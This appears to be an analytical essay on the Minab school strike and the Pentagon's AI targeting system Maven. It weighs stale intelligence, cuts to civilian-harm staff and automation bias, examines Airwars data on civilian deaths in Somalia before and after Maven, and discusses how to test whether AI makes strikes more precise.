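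Bloomberg's account, from officials familiar with the inquiry, gives AI a larger role. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), Bloomberg describes outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

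"Recommended" could mean that Maven picked the site out of a large body of data and proposed it, or that it moved a site already on the list up the order or matched it with a missile. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not independently select or remove targets. Their claim is compatible with a person accepting Maven's recommendation, and a high ranking could still have encouraged someone to approve the target without looking further.

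In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that the Pentagon had already learned how to prevent such strikes and then stopped trying. From 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, wrote a formal policy and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Hegseth, it scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions. The plan also had a military purpose, since experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

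Wes Bryant, a former official who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection office in 2024, gave the Associated Press a more specific version of this complaint. He says cuts ended the office's work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A current list might have saved the school even if the target database was wrong.

However, the neglect began before these cuts. The analyst's note went unused from 2019, including while the civilian-harm programme was running. Bryant says the no-strike list was already well known to be out of date during his time there. The US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing problems with the target database in 2020. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy.

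These explanations can all be partly true. The label was wrong because people had not updated it, the error remained partly because the department had neglected that work, and Maven may have sped up the strike that relied on it. Disagreements about the cause are often disagreements about what would have prevented the strike.

Records that the Pentagon probably holds could settle some of that. The history of the target list would show who added the site and when, and whether Maven had proposed it, ranked it or only displayed it. The platform's logs might show which warning appeared on this target, who dismissed it and how long they spent on the file. The case against AI would be weak if the site had been high on a hand-made strike plan before anyone used Maven, but much stronger if Maven had moved it to the top two days before the war and a reviewer had approved it in seconds.

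To test Crootof's explanation, investigators would need to find out whether the civilian-protection staff had been due to check Minab before they lost their jobs. Knowing what happened to other targets with old intelligence would also help. If reviewers had caught several schools and clinics but missed this one, the process worked badly in one case, whereas if they had caught none, it is doubtful that they were checking at all.

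The military has skipped a review that could have supplied some of these answers. After a notable strike, analysts almost always examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence in the third stage of a battle damage assessment. CNN's sources said nobody had ordered this stage for Minab by early July. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace it. The sources disagreed, saying the two could have gone ahead together.

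### A record in the wrong place

The Minab strike was traceable in one sense. Officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, according to one of CNN's sources, and investigators could find a note from seven years earlier. None of this helped the children, because a missile strike cannot be undone afterwards in the way that an appeal body can cancel a debt. To prevent harm, a record has to reach someone before the launch.

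The analyst who knew the site had changed and the commanders who could have stopped the strike by removing the target were on different systems. Writing a note about the change did not correct the target database, and the commanders did not have the note. A complete audit trail of their decision would have shown them approving a strike on an IRGC facility, because their screens listed the site as one.

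The warnings reached the commanders but were not enough, perhaps partly because they concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify what had changed. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets carry a warning about old information, and that civilians have moved into six of those 600. If a proper check takes two hours, checking all 600 takes 1,200 hours, or three eight-hour shifts for 50 analysts. A commander in a hurry may reason that nearly all the warnings are harmless, and in this example 99% of them are. If the analyst's note had been attached to the Minab entry, one two-hour check could have been enough.

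That arithmetic explains why people skip such warnings, but it does not excuse skipping them. Three more days of checking is a short delay to avoid striking six sites full of civilians, especially when the attacker chooses the date of the war. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

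The military may have repeated the mistake during its own inquiry. Investigators interviewed the service members involved in the strike, and what they learned could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran. According to CNN's sources, Central Command "locked down" this material and let only a handful of officers see it.

### What Central Command changed

In September, Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's summary, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone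 authorises a strike.

These changes address the Minab failure fairly directly. Software that compared the database entry with a map, a website and recent images would have had several chances to detect the school. Such software also suits the task because it can check thousands of sites for contradictions without fatigue, and a person then has to examine only the sites where it finds one.

But Maven cannot correct the official database. If an analyst resolves a contradiction in Maven but nobody corrects the original entry, the old label could reappear in the next target list. Public information has limits too. A new clinic may have no website, and an enemy who knows about the checks could disguise a command post as a clinic.

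The published accounts also leave out what happens when a commander disagrees with a flag. In February, commanders could apparently bypass a warning. A stricter system would take a flagged target off the list until someone had confirmed its current use, and would require a named officer to give a reason for putting it back. Because this could protect a missile launcher that is about to fire, commanders could reasonably have an exception for urgent threats, but a naval compound that has stood in the same place for years would rarely qualify.

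Central Command could test whether the new checks work by adding known schools and hospitals, mislabelled as military sites, to practice target lists. It would learn how many the software flagged and, more importantly, how many the reviewers then removed. Some of the practice lists should be as long as the one for 28 February, with as little time to review them.

At a congressional hearing on the speed of AI targeting on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports the concern about human approval, since a person apparently approved it without establishing what the building was. It is weaker evidence that speed was the problem, because the military had years to check a building that did not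 move. Moving targets are harder to check because a reviewer may have only minutes, and automation bias can make a label on the screen more convincing than it should be.

### Does AI make strikes more precise?

Supporters of Maven argue that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, says that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". If many civilian deaths come from misidentification, a system that puts all the evidence on one screen could well save lives.

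Whether it does depends on how the military uses the time it saves. A team with 100 hours might spend 97 collecting data on one target and three analysing it. If software cuts the collecting to seven hours, the team can spend 93 hours analysing that target, or it can handle ten targets, still with three hours of analysis for each. CSIS's main evidence of Maven's success is a tenfold rise in targets and a much smaller staff, which suggests that the military has used much of the saved time to handle more targets.

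More strikes can kill more civilians even if each strike becomes safer. With ten times as many strikes, civilian deaths per strike would have to fall by 90% just to keep the total the same. Commanders could answer that more strikes early on may shorten a war, and that the total should be judged against what the strikes achieve. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't depend on the strikes being more precise.

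A 2019 strike in Syria shows how AI can be accurate and still contribute to a mistake. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, but the detection could not show who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the men inside were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, a father of five called Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians.

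Shabibi's article, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, also looks at Maven's early use in Somalia. The computer-vision software arrived there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007. Airwars collects claims of civilian harm from public sources such as local and international news, aid and rights groups, and social media. Shabibi compared its records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

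| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. Before Maven, there were about 0.39 recorded civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths reflect a rise to about 0.52 deaths per strike.

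That rise could easily be due to chance, because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31.

A policy change makes the comparison harder still. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. This could account for both more strikes and more deaths per strike. Because the change came nine months before Maven arrived, the "before" period includes strikes under both the strict rule and the looser one. Comparing only those nine months with the later period would reduce the problem but leave even fewer strikes to study.

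It is also uncertain who carried out some of the attacks. Several forces have bombed Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria can attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Narrow criteria can miss American strikes, since the United States has a history of presenting its covert strikes as the work of others.

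Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Shabibi's main claim is more modest, that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm, and it is a reasonable answer to anyone who asserts that it did. But the same gaps in the data would probably have hidden a reduction, so the figures do not show that Maven failed to make individual strikes safer.

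Central Command's chief technology officer publicly linked Maven to a series of strikes in Iraq, saying that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. This was the first such statement about individual strikes. A later Pentagon review accepted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and noted reports of up to three civilian deaths.

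The Pentagon is much better placed than Airwars to find out whether AI improves precision. It knows which strikes used Maven, which rules applied and what the people who approved each strike saw. It could compare similar strikes with and without AI and count the civilians killed in each group. The count would need to include deaths reported by outside investigators, because the Pentagon's own damage assessments can miss deaths if nobody asks people on the ground.
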